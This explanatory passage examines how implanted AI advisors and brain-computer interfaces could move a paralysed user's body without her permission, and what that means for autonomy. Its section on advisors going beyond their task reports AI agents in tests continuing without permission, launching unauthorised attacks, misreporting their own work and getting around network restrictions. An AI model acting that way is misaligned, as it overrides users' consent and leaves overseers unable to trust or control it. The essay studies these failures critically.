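All the muscle experiments above used healthy volunteers. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reports on a man paralysed in all four limbs, who used the same kind of implant and forearm sleeve as Burkhart.

The researchers asked him to attempt one of four movements, such as opening or closing his hand. The sleeve then produced either the movement the software had decoded or its opposite. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual hand, which also made either the decoded movement or its opposite. After each trial, the researchers asked him whether he had generated the movement.

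He consistently said yes when his real hand and the virtual hand both did what the software had decoded, and no when both did the opposite. When only one hand matched, his answers varied, and it made little difference which one. He sometimes said a movement was his when the virtual hand did what he was attempting but the sleeve moved his real hand the opposite way. On these conflicting trials, his answer was related to the timing of a slow brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement, so the state of his brain beforehand may have affected how he judged the result.

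This is the closest evidence to the case of an implanted advisor, but it comes from one man, and the illusion required a screen that showed him a false hand. He also could not feel the position of his finger joints, so he relied almost entirely on the screen to know what his fingers were doing. A person who could see her own hand would have noticed it opening when she was trying to close it. She might not notice if she were looking elsewhere and had a similar loss of feeling.

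### Why feeling in control does not establish permission

A user can report that she felt in control because the device did what she intended, or because she didn't notice its contribution and thought the movement was her own. In Kasahara's first experiment, the pulse produced the tap that participants wanted and vibrating motors made the pulse hard to detect, so a high rating could result from either or both.

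Neither explanation settles whether the person permitted a movement. Suppose the woman with the phone and the glass has told her advisor to carry out only the movements it decodes from her brain and never to choose a target from her habits, but it keeps using her habits anyway. She usually does want the glass, so her hand usually goes where she was trying to send it, and those reaches feel like her own. They are all still unsanctioned, because she forbade the advisor to choose targets that way. An override she did sanction in advance, such as keeping her hand off a healing wound, may feel like something pushing her arm against her will.

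Veillette and colleagues have a similar worry about devices that use language models to "autocomplete" instructions decoded from the brain. These devices may threaten users' autonomy if users cannot notice when the output differs from what they intended.

The experiments only partly support this concern. Most participants tapped with one finger, the tap took a fraction of a second, and they already wanted to make it. When they had no intention to move, or when the machine used the wrong hand, they usually knew that the movement was not theirs. A reach across a table takes much longer, which gives the user far more time to notice that something is wrong. The evidence is therefore strongest for a device that speeds up, completes or slightly adjusts what its user is already doing, and weak for one that makes her do something she never considered. Delgado's patient is the main exception, and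 the people who found a purpose in the Chicago suit's pointless elbow movements are a milder one.

In some ways, it was probably easier for participants to notice when a machine had moved them in the laboratory than it would be at home. They knew that a stimulator would move them, and in several experiments the researchers asked after every trial who had caused the movement. Someone who is watching television while her device feeds her has no reason to keep asking that. But many of the volunteers had never felt muscle stimulation before, and a person who lives with an implant for years might learn to recognise the movements it causes.

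The timing results are also hard to apply to someone who cannot move at all. A gain of 80 milliseconds is relative to a person's own reaction, and the woman has no unaided reach to compare it with. The stimulator supplies the force for every movement she makes, so feeling that a machine is moving her arm would not help her find the unsanctioned movements. She would need to know whether she or the advisor chose each one. When the advisor chooses the movement she was about to choose, she can find out only from a record of what it decoded and what it decided.

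## How a device comes to act without permission

An arm connected to an implanted AI advisor could move without the user's permission for five main reasons. The decoder could detect an attempt she never made, or carry out a movement she was only considering. The advisor could go beyond the task she gave it, or overrule her for her own good. Someone else could also take control of the device. Researchers have counted false detections in people with implants, but the evidence for the other causes comes mostly from laboratory tasks, software agents, other medical devices and hypothetical cases.

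### False triggers

A decoder that runs all day has to recognise when its user is not trying to do anything. *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection* reports that some fast brain-controlled spellers cannot do this, because they select a command at fixed intervals and so give a random output whenever the user stops to think. A device for everyday use has to check continually whether the user is attempting anything, so errors accumulate even if the error rate is tiny.

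Suppose the woman with the phone and the glass has a decoder that checks once a second for 16 waking hours, or 57,600 times a day, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time when she is at rest. It would still wrongly detect an attempt to move about 58 times a day, and her arm would move each time. If she also makes 200 deliberate movements a day, more than a fifth of her arm's movements are unwanted.

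Running two checks each second, and moving the arm only if both detect an attempt to move, reduces unwanted movements by an amount that depends on whether the checks' errors are independent. If they are, both checks fail together once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001), and she gets one unwanted movement about every 17 days. If whatever causes the first error also causes the second half the time, the rate is 0.001 × 0.5, and she gets about 29 a day. The second check also blocks some real attempts. If each check catches 95 per cent of them, and the misses are independent, the arm moves for only about 90 per cent.

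Errors in real brain recordings cluster. Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues (2026), in *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, studied a woman with ALS whose implant only recorded brain activity. By day, she clicked by attempting to tap her fingers, and an attempt lasting more than 7.6 seconds opened a window for calling her carers. They ran the same software on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she was not using the system. It would have produced 245 unintended clicks an hour, or about one every 15 seconds, and 13 signals an hour long enough to open the calling window. Independent errors would almost never occur together for that long, so her brain activity at night must sometimes have kept the signal high for seconds at a time.

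To solve this, the team asked her to produce a pattern that a sleeping brain is unlikely to produce. She attempted to move her hand during one four-second cycle of her ventilator, rested during the next, and repeated this for about a minute and a half. Over 337 logged nights, false calls occurred on 8 per cent of nights and missed calls on 15 per cent. She was satisfied with the system, which was her only way to ask for help at night. A minute and a half would be far too long for a device that helps someone pick up a glass.

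Daytime rates are lower, and they depend partly on what the user prefers. In 2007, Bashashati, Ward and Birch reported in *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* that a switch controlled through scalp electrodes detected 41 per cent of finger movements at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. At one check a second, that rate would produce 576 false triggers in a 16-hour day.

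*A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording implant in a man with ALS. Every 100 milliseconds, the software classified his brain activity as "grasp" or "rest". At first, it clicked only if the last seven results were all "grasp", and the median rate of false clicks was 1.74 an hour. The team later required only four of the seven. The median rose to 6.03 an hour, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the delay before a click appeared fell from 0.93 to 0.68 seconds. The man preferred the more sensitive setting.

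Over 16 hours, those rates would give about 28 and 96 false clicks. The estimate is rough because the team measured the rates while he was spelling, not while he was resting or talking. He might also have chosen differently if each false click had moved his arm.

A stricter setting is not always safer. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviewed 42 articles, in which user safety was the most frequently raised issue. One of its examples is a brain-controlled wheelchair that fails while its user is crossing a street.

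False triggers are also hard to count, because only the user knows what she was attempting. Leinders and colleagues could not count them during the day, since nobody had logged which clicks the woman intended. In *Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity in stroke patients*, where detected movement attempts triggered stimulation of a leg nerve, patients extended their right index finger to confirm a correct detection, and the researchers counted all other detections as false.

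### When the signal comes from somewhere else

A closed-loop stimulator can also respond to a signal from outside the brain. In *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?*, Sousa and Tinkhauser (2025) describe a 41-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulator was meant to respond to a brain rhythm but was being triggered by his heartbeat. Its battery unit was in the left side of his chest. During testing in the clinic, doctors saw peaks in the recording 89 times a minute, and the peaks shrank when he raised his arms, which moved the unit away from his heart.

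Movement can cause a similar error. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) followed eight patients with a commercially available stimulator that raises its current when a rhythm linked to slowness and stiffness grows stronger. Involuntary movements can create electrical interference that looks like this rhythm, so the device raises the current, which can make the movements worse and create more interference. The team confirmed in one patient that walking produced such interference, and made his device wait longer before responding. Six of the eight patients chose to keep adaptive stimulation, so for most of them the benefits outweighed these problems, although the patients knew which kind of stimulation they were getting.

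These stimulators change symptoms but do not carry out a chosen movement. Animal experiments come closer to doing so. In *Brain-controlled modulation of spinal circuits improves recovery from spinal cord injury*, a decoder triggered spinal cord stimulation when it predicted that an injured rat was about to lift its foot. In five rats, the decoder correctly withheld stimulation 97.6 per cent of the time.

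An implant can deliver an unnecessary pulse and still act within the patient's permission. The epilepsy implant already in use stimulates most patients between 600 and 2,000 times a day, for a total of less than five minutes. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* explains that nobody can tell which of the detected patterns would have become seizures, so the idea of a false detection doesn't really apply. The patient has agreed to stimulation whenever the pattern appears. The woman's permission covers only movements she attempts, so the device exceeds it if it starts a movement when she has attempted nothing.

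### Movements the user decided against

The woman's phone rings. She thinks about answering, sees that it is her brother and decides to let it ring. Her hand picks up the phone anyway. The decoder correctly identified her brain activity as a reach for the phone, but she never meant to make the movement.

A device could act without permission because people often train its decoder by imagining movements. *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a 27-year-old man, paralyzed in all four limbs, who spent 80 sessions imagining four movements of his finger and wrist. If imagining a movement is the command, the user has no obvious way to think about the movement without giving the command. Decoders trained on attempted movements should separate thought from action better, though probably not perfectly.

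The brain also produces movement patterns when the person doesn't intend to move. Leinders and colleagues cite a study of how learned movement patterns replay in the motor cortex during sleep. In that study, a decoder produced false cursor movements from the brain recordings of a sleeping BCI user.

No one knows how often a device would carry out a movement its user had decided against. The evidence is indirect. Recordings from the premotor cortex and experiments on cancelled movements suggest that a device that acts too early could leave the user too little time to change their mind.

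### An advisor that goes beyond its task

False triggers and premature movements arise when a device reads the brain. An AI advisor could also understand a request perfectly and still do more than its user allowed. The best evidence for this comes from software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It had also become better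 at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. Both articles rely on OpenAI's description of its own tests, and neither reports how often the model overstepped.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, when it gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

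That reasoning would be a serious problem in an implant, because nobody can list every movement they forbid. Suppose the woman asks her advisor to reorder her medication. The pharmacy's app requires a fingerprint to approve the payment, so the advisor presses her thumb to the phone. She had allowed it to pick up the phone and use the app, but she had never said whether it could approve a payment with her thumbprint.

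The conflict between persistence and permission would also carry over to an implant. An advisor that gives up whenever a glass is hard to reach is of little use to someone who cannot reach it herself, so its makers would have good reason to train it to keep trying. Inaccurate reporting would matter even more, because she could not rely on a record of her movements written by a model that misreports its own actions.

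None of these tests involved a device that moves a body, and their failure rates don't apply to one. A software agent can find new tools and accounts, whereas an arm stimulator is limited to its stored movements. A model that attacks simulated computer systems in a test may never act without permission when it is moving a person's arm to fetch a glass.

An implant would leave less time for correction, because an unwanted reach of the arm takes only a few seconds. By comparison, on 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and accessed a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

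### Overruling the user for her own good

An advisor could also act against its user's present wish because its designers or its training made it put her welfare first. A designer could do this with a simple rule that makes the device raise a glass to her lips if she has drunk nothing for four hours, whatever she says.

Software could also learn to overrule her without anyone intending it. For example, developers might reward the advisor for the amount of water she drinks but not penalise it for ignoring a refusal. If she drinks more when it lifts the glass during her favourite programme than when it asks first, it could learn through trial and error to lift the glass without her permission.

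From the outside, one such movement might look just like a misheard "no", but the difference would appear over many refusals. A faulty microphone should sometimes fail on "yes" as well, while an advisor trained this way would fail mainly when she turned down a drink.

The closest existing practice is much milder. Patients with deep brain stimulators can adjust their own settings, but only within limits a clinician has chosen, as Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues explain in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018). A patient who wants a stronger current than the limit allows cannot have it. But he knew about the limit when he accepted the device, and the limit doesn't make him do anything. The more intrusive examples, such as Mueller and colleagues' device that slows a person's walk to protect the heart, are hypothetical.

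### Control by someone else

If a device accepts settings from outside, someone other than its user can change them. This is often essential. Clinicians, for instance, have to adjust a deep brain stimulator wirelessly to find what works for each patient, and the patient agrees to this. An adjustment is unsanctioned if it goes beyond what the patient agreed to, such as when a clinician increases an implanted AI advisor's share of control without telling her.

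A manufacturer, even with good intentions, could change how her arm behaves through a software update. Candrea and colleagues simulated repeatedly retraining their click detector on the man's recent use. The detector would have caught 99.1 per cent of his attempts instead of 97.3, but the median rate of false clicks would have risen from about 9 an hour to 38. If an update did this to the woman's device, her arm would move without her command about four times as often, and she would have given no new permission.

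An employer might gain control by paying for the device. For example, a woman's employer might supply the advisor and set it to return her hand to the keyboard when she reaches for her phone during working hours. Even if she had agreed to this in her contract, the movement would be unsanctioned once she withdrew her permission.

A brain implant can act without permission when a third party takes unauthorised control of it, which is called brainjacking. In 2018, Pugh and colleagues considered brainjacking technically feasible but knew of no attack on a deep brain stimulation system. They thought this might change because attacks on insulin pumps, pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces had already been documented.

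Their assessment is now eight years old. Since then, stimulators that adjust themselves have reached the market, and AI has become much better at finding security flaws. According to Mint, OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, discover new flaws and develop attacks without human help. Manufacturers can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. The absence of a known attack in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that implants are safe today, but none of this is evidence that anyone has attacked one.

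### Brainjacking and autonomy

Pugh and colleagues argue that brainjacking does not always reduce a person's autonomy. They distinguish practical autonomy, the ability to carry out one's plans, from decisional autonomy, which depends on whether one's decisions reflect one's own desires and plans. They apply this distinction to three hypothetical patients with deep brain stimulation.

Alex has Parkinson's disease, and an attacker switches off the stimulation that helps him move. He loses practical autonomy, but he still wants the same things. This harm is serious but not new, since an attack on a pacemaker could do something similar. If Alex had refused stimulation and the attacker switched it on, that too could violate his practical autonomy, even if he moved better, because it would override his choice.

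Betty has severe anorexia. Stimulation seems to help her eat, but she comes to see the anorexia as part of who she is and no longer wants treatment. Her parents consider taking control of the device. If they did, and she then decided to eat, philosophers would disagree about whether the decision was hers. On an internalist account, the decision is hers if she endorses her desire to eat when she reflects on it. On an externalist account, the origin of the desire also matters, and she might well object to one that her parents had caused through the device. Pugh and colleagues do not choose between these accounts, so they leave open whether the parents' intervention would increase her decisional autonomy or violate it.

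Carl's stimulation relieves his Parkinson's disease but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. An attacker switches it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone. Even after the stimulation stops, he wonders whether he can trust that any of his actions are his own.

Carl's case leads to the broadest part of the argument, which concerns freedom from domination. A person is dominated if someone has arbitrary power over him, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master who gives no orders is still not free, because the master could give them. On this view, the mere possibility of an attack makes every patient with a vulnerable implant less free.

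On this argument, power over an implant is domination only if it is arbitrary. Otherwise, every patient with a programmable device would be dominated, because clinicians and manufacturers can also change how the device behaves. A clinician who needs the patient's agreement and has to answer for misuse has far less arbitrary power than an intruder. The argument therefore supports restricting and supervising everyone's access more than it supports refusing the implant.

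If someone hacked the woman's muscle stimulator, her situation would be closer to Alex's than to Betty's or Carl's. Her arm might move, or fail to move, but her wishes would remain her own. If brainjacking is objectionable because it takes the patient out of the decision, the same objection applies to a closed-loop device that nobody has hacked. The patient has consented to the device, but Pugh and colleagues ask whether replacing her judgement with an algorithm always respects her autonomy more than an unauthorised intervention by a well-meaning person.

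### Which causes are best documented, and which need AI

The table ranks the causes by how close the evidence comes to an implant that moves its user.

| Cause | Closest evidence | Does it need a capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers | False clicks with recording implants, and mistaken responses by brain stimulators, in patients | No; any closed-loop device can make this error |
| Control by someone else | Attacks on other medical implants and on BCIs | No; the device only has to accept outside settings |
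| Going beyond the task | Tests and incidents with software agents | Yes |
| Movements the user decided against | Indirect evidence from brain recordings and laboratory tasks | No; a decoder that acts too early is enough |
| Overruling the user for her own good | Hypothetical cases, with clinicians' limits as a mild real example | No for a fixed rule; the learned form needs software that learns from results |

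The order of the second and third causes is debatable. Testers have measured how often software agents exceed their scope, but Pugh and colleagues give no rate for attacks on implants. However, those attacks involved devices in or connected to the body, and no software agent in these tests could move a person's body.

Only one of the five causes requires a capable AI, but such an AI could change the consequences of the others. A false trigger in a simple stimulator might close the woman's hand for a moment, while the same error in an advisor that plans whole tasks could make her arm reach for the glass, lift it and tip water into her mouth. The advisor could also prevent some false triggers, for example by keeping her arm still when the camera shows nothing within reach.

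## What override does to a person's autonomy

An unsanctioned movement can wrong a person in several ways at once. When the advisor moves the woman's hand to the glass while she is trying to reach the phone, it acts on her body, stops her from moving as she wants and prevents her from carrying out her decision. Depending on how the device works, it may also interfere with her mind.

### Movement, body, mind and choice

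Freedom of movement is the ability to move as one wants without interference. Bodily integrity is a person's claim that nobody may act on her body without her consent. Mental integrity is a similar claim over the mind. Lavazza (2018) defines it in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* as a person's mastery of her mental states and brain data, so that nobody can read, spread or alter them without her consent to condition her in any way.

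In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas understand autonomy as using one's capacity to make decisions that fit one's own values, beliefs and preferences, and to carry out those decisions, alone or with help.

Suppose three devices each get the woman to drink when she would rather phone her brother, and she has given none of them permission. The first stimulates her muscles so that her arm lifts the glass. The second stimulates her brain, making her want water so much that she reaches for the glass herself. The third talks to her until she changes her mind.

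| | Moving her arm | Creating an urge | Persuading her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of movement | Lost while the device overrides her | Intact, since her arm goes where she now wants | Intact |
| Bodily integrity | Violated | Violated, because current enters her brain | Intact |
| Mental integrity | Intact, unless the device misuses her brain data | Violated | Depends on the method |
| Autonomy | She cannot carry out her decision | Her decision may no longer reflect her values | Depends on whether she can weigh the advice |

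The muscle stimulator doesn't change what she wants, but the advisor that controls it also reads recordings of her brain activity. If she had allowed the advisor to use the recordings only to decode her reaches, using them to detect when she was too tired to object would breach her mental integrity as Lavazza defines it.

Creating an urge most directly damages her ability to decide. Pugh and colleagues find brainjacking of deep brain stimulators especially worrying because an attacker could influence the circuits behind a patient's thoughts, feelings and motives.

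Persuasion is harder to classify. Taken literally, Lavazza's definition might cover a friend who talks her into drinking more water, because the friend tries to change her mind without first asking for consent. A better test is whether the persuader gives her reasons she can weigh and reject. An advisor might be much more persuasive than a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

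### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential hierarchical account of what makes a desire a person's own. People have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. On Frankfurt's account, she acts of her own free will when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her to act.

If the woman simply wants her phone, the account clearly implies that the reach for the glass is not her action, because it does not come from any desire of hers. It also prevents her from reaching for the phone, which would have been her action.

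But suppose she thinks she spends too long on her phone and wishes it attracted her less. The advisor has then blocked a desire she would rather not have. She may be pleased, but blocking that desire does not make her act on one she approves of. If a brain stimulator instead made her thirst stronger than the pull of the phone, she would be acting on a desire she endorsed. Under the account, that action would be her own, even though a device had produced the desire.

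The endorsement account of autonomy has a weakness, because a device that can produce a desire might also produce the person's endorsement of it. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) considers a good person who has been brainwashed into doing wrong. She still acts on her own beliefs and desires, so Richter says she acts intentionally and, in a limited sense, autonomously, but we would not hold her morally responsible.

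An implant could also affect a decision without producing any desire. Kiener and Douglas imagine Robert, who has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies his emotions. He is offered a stressful job in a city far from his family, friends and therapist. Whenever he starts to feel anxious about it, the implant calms him, so he takes the job, and his mental health suffers. Robert may well have endorsed his wish to take the job, so he would pass Frankfurt's test. But the implant suppressed the anxiety that would have made him aware of how much he stood to lose.

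### Depending on other people

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people run their lives with the help of others. On these accounts, a person can depend on someone and still be autonomous, and the right help can increase their autonomy. For example, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* that a patient could choose a close caregiver to help adjust the stimulation.

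The woman has needed help with every glass of water since her injury. When she asks for the phone and her carer passes it, he is helping her carry out her decision. If he always passes the water instead because he thinks she ought to drink, he undermines her autonomy without touching her. The advisor's reach for the glass raises the same question of whether the advisor changes what it does when she corrects it.

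An override can also make other people think worse of her. If the phone rings and her hand goes to the glass instead, her brother may conclude that she didn't want to talk to him. Lavazza and Richter both discuss a hypothetical case in which a woman with a self-adjusting brain stimulator for depression goes to a funeral. The device counteracts her grief as if it were a symptom, and in Lavazza's version the other mourners think she is insensitive. Lavazza based the case on a real one, but extended it.

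Relational accounts risk letting relatives who feel they know the woman best take control of her device and call it support. To rule this out, these accounts have to give her the final say over which help she accepts.

A device probably cannot fully replace a carer, even if it gives the same help. In Richter's view, people are autonomous partly because they recognise one another as autonomous. A device can track its user and predict her behaviour, but it does not recognise her as a person. She usually can't see how it works, and she may not be able to reason with it as she could with a carer.

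### Devices that advise and devices that act

*A Threat to Autonomy?* (Gilbert, 2015) discusses implants that predict events in the brain, such as epileptic seizures. An advisory device warns the patient, who can then take medicine or move somewhere safe. An automatic device responds by itself, for instance by releasing a drug. According to Richter, Gilbert points out that the patient would not consent to each activation of an automatic device, so she has to give informed consent at the start and should be able to switch the device off at any time.

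An advisory device seems better for autonomy because the patient still makes the decision. Gilbert worries that she may come to defer to it. If its warnings have been right for months, she has good reason to trust them over her own feelings, and she may eventually follow the advice without considering it. The woman with the phone and the glass might answer "yes" to "The glass?" so often that the question no longer gives her a real choice.

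Deference does not always reduce a person's autonomy, though. People rely on weather forecasts, for example, and a seizure forecast is similar because it gives the patient information about her brain that she cannot get herself. Advice to stay at home on the day of her sister's wedding is different, because she has to decide how much risk attending is worth. If she defers on that question, she gives up far more autonomy than she does by relying on the forecast.

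Warnings can also be a burden. Richter cites the argument that a patient who knows more about her coming seizures has more control, but also comes under pressure to do whatever is safest. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018) likewise concludes that keeping patients involved in the decision can improve their quality of life but has ethical drawbacks.

### What patients and researchers report

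Some of the best evidence on advisory implants comes from the first trial of one in people. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 patients who received the implant. All had epilepsy that drugs did not control. The implant recorded activity from the surface of the brain and sent seizure forecasts to a handheld unit, which warned the patient with lights and sounds. It could not move the patient's body.

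Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One man said he could get on with what he wanted to do, including playing cricket. Patient 6, a woman, said she could bake and take a bath safely. The device had seemed "like an alien" to her at first, but she came to experience it as part of herself. "It became me," she said, and "with this device I found myself." The researchers call this embodiment.

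Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She had coped with epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist, and the device was "always beeping and always red". She said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and that she was different from everyone else all the time instead of only during a seizure. She became depressed. Another patient ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

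Patient 3 felt less in control because of the information her device gave her, even though it did nothing to her body and nobody overrode her. A device can therefore harm a person's sense of autonomy even if she makes every decision herself. But Patient 3 had been depressed before, and it is impossible to tell from the interviews how much of her distress the device caused.

Patient 6 said she felt that "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she had a distorted idea of what she could do. Feeling able to do anything could be dangerous for someone who still has seizures.

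Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that six interviews cannot be generalised to other patients, and that a person's own account cannot establish whether she really had more control. They still suggest that, until more is known, doctors may refuse such implants to patients who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. This suggestion is based mainly on Patient 3, which is little evidence for a restriction that could deny others a device most of the interviewees found helpful.

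Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all involved in trials of adaptive deep brain stimulation, which adjusts its own current automatically. Thirteen of them (57 per cent) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over the stimulation. More raised concerns about data privacy (91 per cent) and safety (83 per cent), and fewer about changes to personality (30 per cent).

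One researcher thought loss of control would matter more in psychiatry, because patients may see a tremor as a fault in the body but their mood as part of who they are. Others were less worried. Patients in some trials could switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation whenever they liked, and one researcher said patients trusted the people who set the device.

Some researchers also feared giving patients too much control. Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder can act on the brain's reward circuits, and a patient who could turn it up freely might misuse it. Kiener and Douglas describe a hypothetical patient, Daniel, who has complete control over his device and finds a setting that makes him deeply calm. As he keeps increasing it, the search for calm takes over his life and he has less and less control over himself.

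The 57 per cent figure counts researchers who brought up autonomy in interviews that asked specifically about automatic adjustment, not researchers who thought the devices reduced it. None of them spoke as a patient, and some did not clearly distinguish autonomy from the feeling of autonomy. The stimulation they studied treats symptoms and does not choose a person's movements. Muñoz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most patients with conventional stimulators preferred to leave the settings mainly to their clinicians.

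### What Lavazza would require of a device

Lavazza thinks that laws alone cannot protect mental integrity and that makers should build the protection into the device. A neural prosthesis should be able to detect, signal and stop any unauthorised reading, alteration or spread of brain data. The same rule should apply to every connected system that decodes brain activity.

The signal matters because a patient might not notice an intrusion. If tampering with her brain stimulator changed her behaviour, she and the people around her could easily mistake the change for a side effect of treatment. Lavazza also proposes that only the patient or her legal representative should hold the keys for extracting her brain data, and that professionals' level of access should depend on their role. He accepts that the patient cannot have sole control, because she will always need experts to maintain and reprogram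 the device.

These requirements would protect the woman well against an intruder but less well against her own advisor. The advisor has permission to read her brain, so no alarm would sound when it chose the glass. The stimulator acts on her arm muscles, which a rule about brain data does not clearly cover. To protect her from override, the rule would have to cover movements as well as data, and something other than the advisor would have to check whether she had authorised each movement.

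Lavazza is also unsure whether the right to mental integrity is absolute. A car that monitored its driver's brain for lapses in attention might prevent serious accidents, and he suggests that judges could allow exceptions case by case. But he warns that more exceptions would make the right easier to violate.

### Control that people already hand over

The woman could not move her arm at all before she got the implant, so the device does not threaten control that she already had. Even if it sometimes picks the wrong object, it lets her do things for herself that she previously had to ask others to do. Giving it up to avoid every possible override would probably reduce her autonomy more than the overrides would.

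People without implants also make many movements without consciously directing them. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot pan before the person decides to move it, and an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. Richter argues that most human decisions and actions involve some automatic processing, so it is a mistake to judge a patient with an implant by a standard of fully conscious control that nobody meets.

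He therefore divides autonomy into three levels:

- Operational autonomy is freedom to choose the means to a goal. The advisor uses it when it works out how to grip the glass.
- Strategic autonomy is freedom to choose or rank goals within a general framework, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour. The advisor uses it when it picks the glass over the phone.
- Moral autonomy is the ability to recognise a principle as one's own reason for acting. The woman uses it when she decides that she ought to phone her brother because she promised to.

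Richter thinks a device can, within limits, take almost complete responsibility for operational choices. It can take some responsibility for strategic choices if a person can stop it, but none for moral ones. Delegation is acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. It becomes a problem when the device changes or ranks goals in ways she cannot understand, assess, challenge or interrupt.

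By this standard, the woman loses nothing important when the advisor works out the grip. It is less clear that this holds when the advisor chooses the glass. She can say "stop" once her hand is moving, but she may not know that the advisor based the choice on her habits, so she cannot easily challenge its reasoning.

Richter's principle is sensible, but it gives no way to measure whether autonomy has increased. Suppose the advisor helps the woman do 50 things a day instead of ten, but she chose only 30 of them. She now does more things that she chose, but also 20 that she didn't. His paper is conceptual and reports no new data, and he accepts that researchers still have to make the three levels testable.

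An implanted advisor that controls a person's movements differs from a reflex because its manufacturer can change it with a software update, and it can serve someone else's purposes. It also differs from a habit, which comes from what the person has done herself and which she can try to break. The advisor may keep acting on her old habits after she has changed.

Burwell and colleagues reviewed the literature on BCIs and found that many writers, though not all, worried about autonomy. One of them, the philosopher Walter Glannon, thought brain stimulation gave no reason to revise the concept of autonomy, but he doubted whether an action that comes mostly from a device belongs to the person.

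Kiener and Douglas go further than Richter in defending devices that are hard to resist. They imagine Alex, a student with epilepsy, whose implant makes him feel tired when he has studied so long that he risks a seizure. The urge to rest is strong, and he would sometimes ignore a gentler prompt. But he wants to avoid seizures, and having fewer leaves him freer to live as he likes. The influence therefore supports his autonomy overall, even though he cannot easily resist it.

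The example works because Kiener and Douglas stipulate that the urges match Alex's own goals. They acknowledge that an AI device now partly controls what he does. If the device began to make him tired whenever he stayed out late with friends, he might find it very hard to tell that its aims no longer matched his.

### When a device could override a present wish

Suppose the woman is walking downstairs with her phone in her hand and slips. Her advisor opens her fingers to drop the phone and closes her hand around the rail. This is an override, because she was trying to hold on to the phone. Most people would be grateful for it, although it would require a faster and more precise stimulator than any available today.

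John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought a bystander could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge were only risky, and the man knew it, the bystander could warn him but should let him decide.

The woman wanted to keep hold of her phone because she hadn't realised she was falling. There was no time to ask her, the danger was serious, and the device needed her hand only for a moment. Richter similarly concludes that devices for epilepsy should intervene automatically when a decision has to be made too quickly for the patient to gather the information she needs, especially if her safety or someone else's is at stake. But the patient should be able to override the device once she is well informed and understands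 the consequences.

This reasoning does not justify a device lifting a glass to her lips because she has drunk nothing for four hours. Water may be good for her, but the device has plenty of time to ask her first.

The device's error rate also matters. Suppose the woman has a dangerous slip once a month, and the software mistakenly detects one once a day. About 30 of every 31 grabs would then override her needlessly, and some might unbalance her and cause a fall. One successful rescue is not enough to justify a general policy of grabbing the rail.

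The harder case is a competent user who objects. Suppose the woman has told her advisor never to grab anything to save her from a fall. She knows she could break her hip, but she hates having her hand taken over and prefers the risk. Mill's reasoning no longer supports the override, because she understands the danger.

Even if a broken hip would reduce her autonomy far more than a moment's loss of control over her hand, that would not justify overruling her competent refusal. If a gain in future autonomy were enough, it would also justify forcibly stopping people from smoking or climbing mountains. Kiener and Douglas compare a patient undergoing treatment to a climber who steps down to find a better way up, but the patient in that example chose the treatment himself.

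Another reply is that the refusal does not express what she really wants. Lavazza draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that someone who claims to know a person's "true" self can force almost anything on her and say that she has chosen it.

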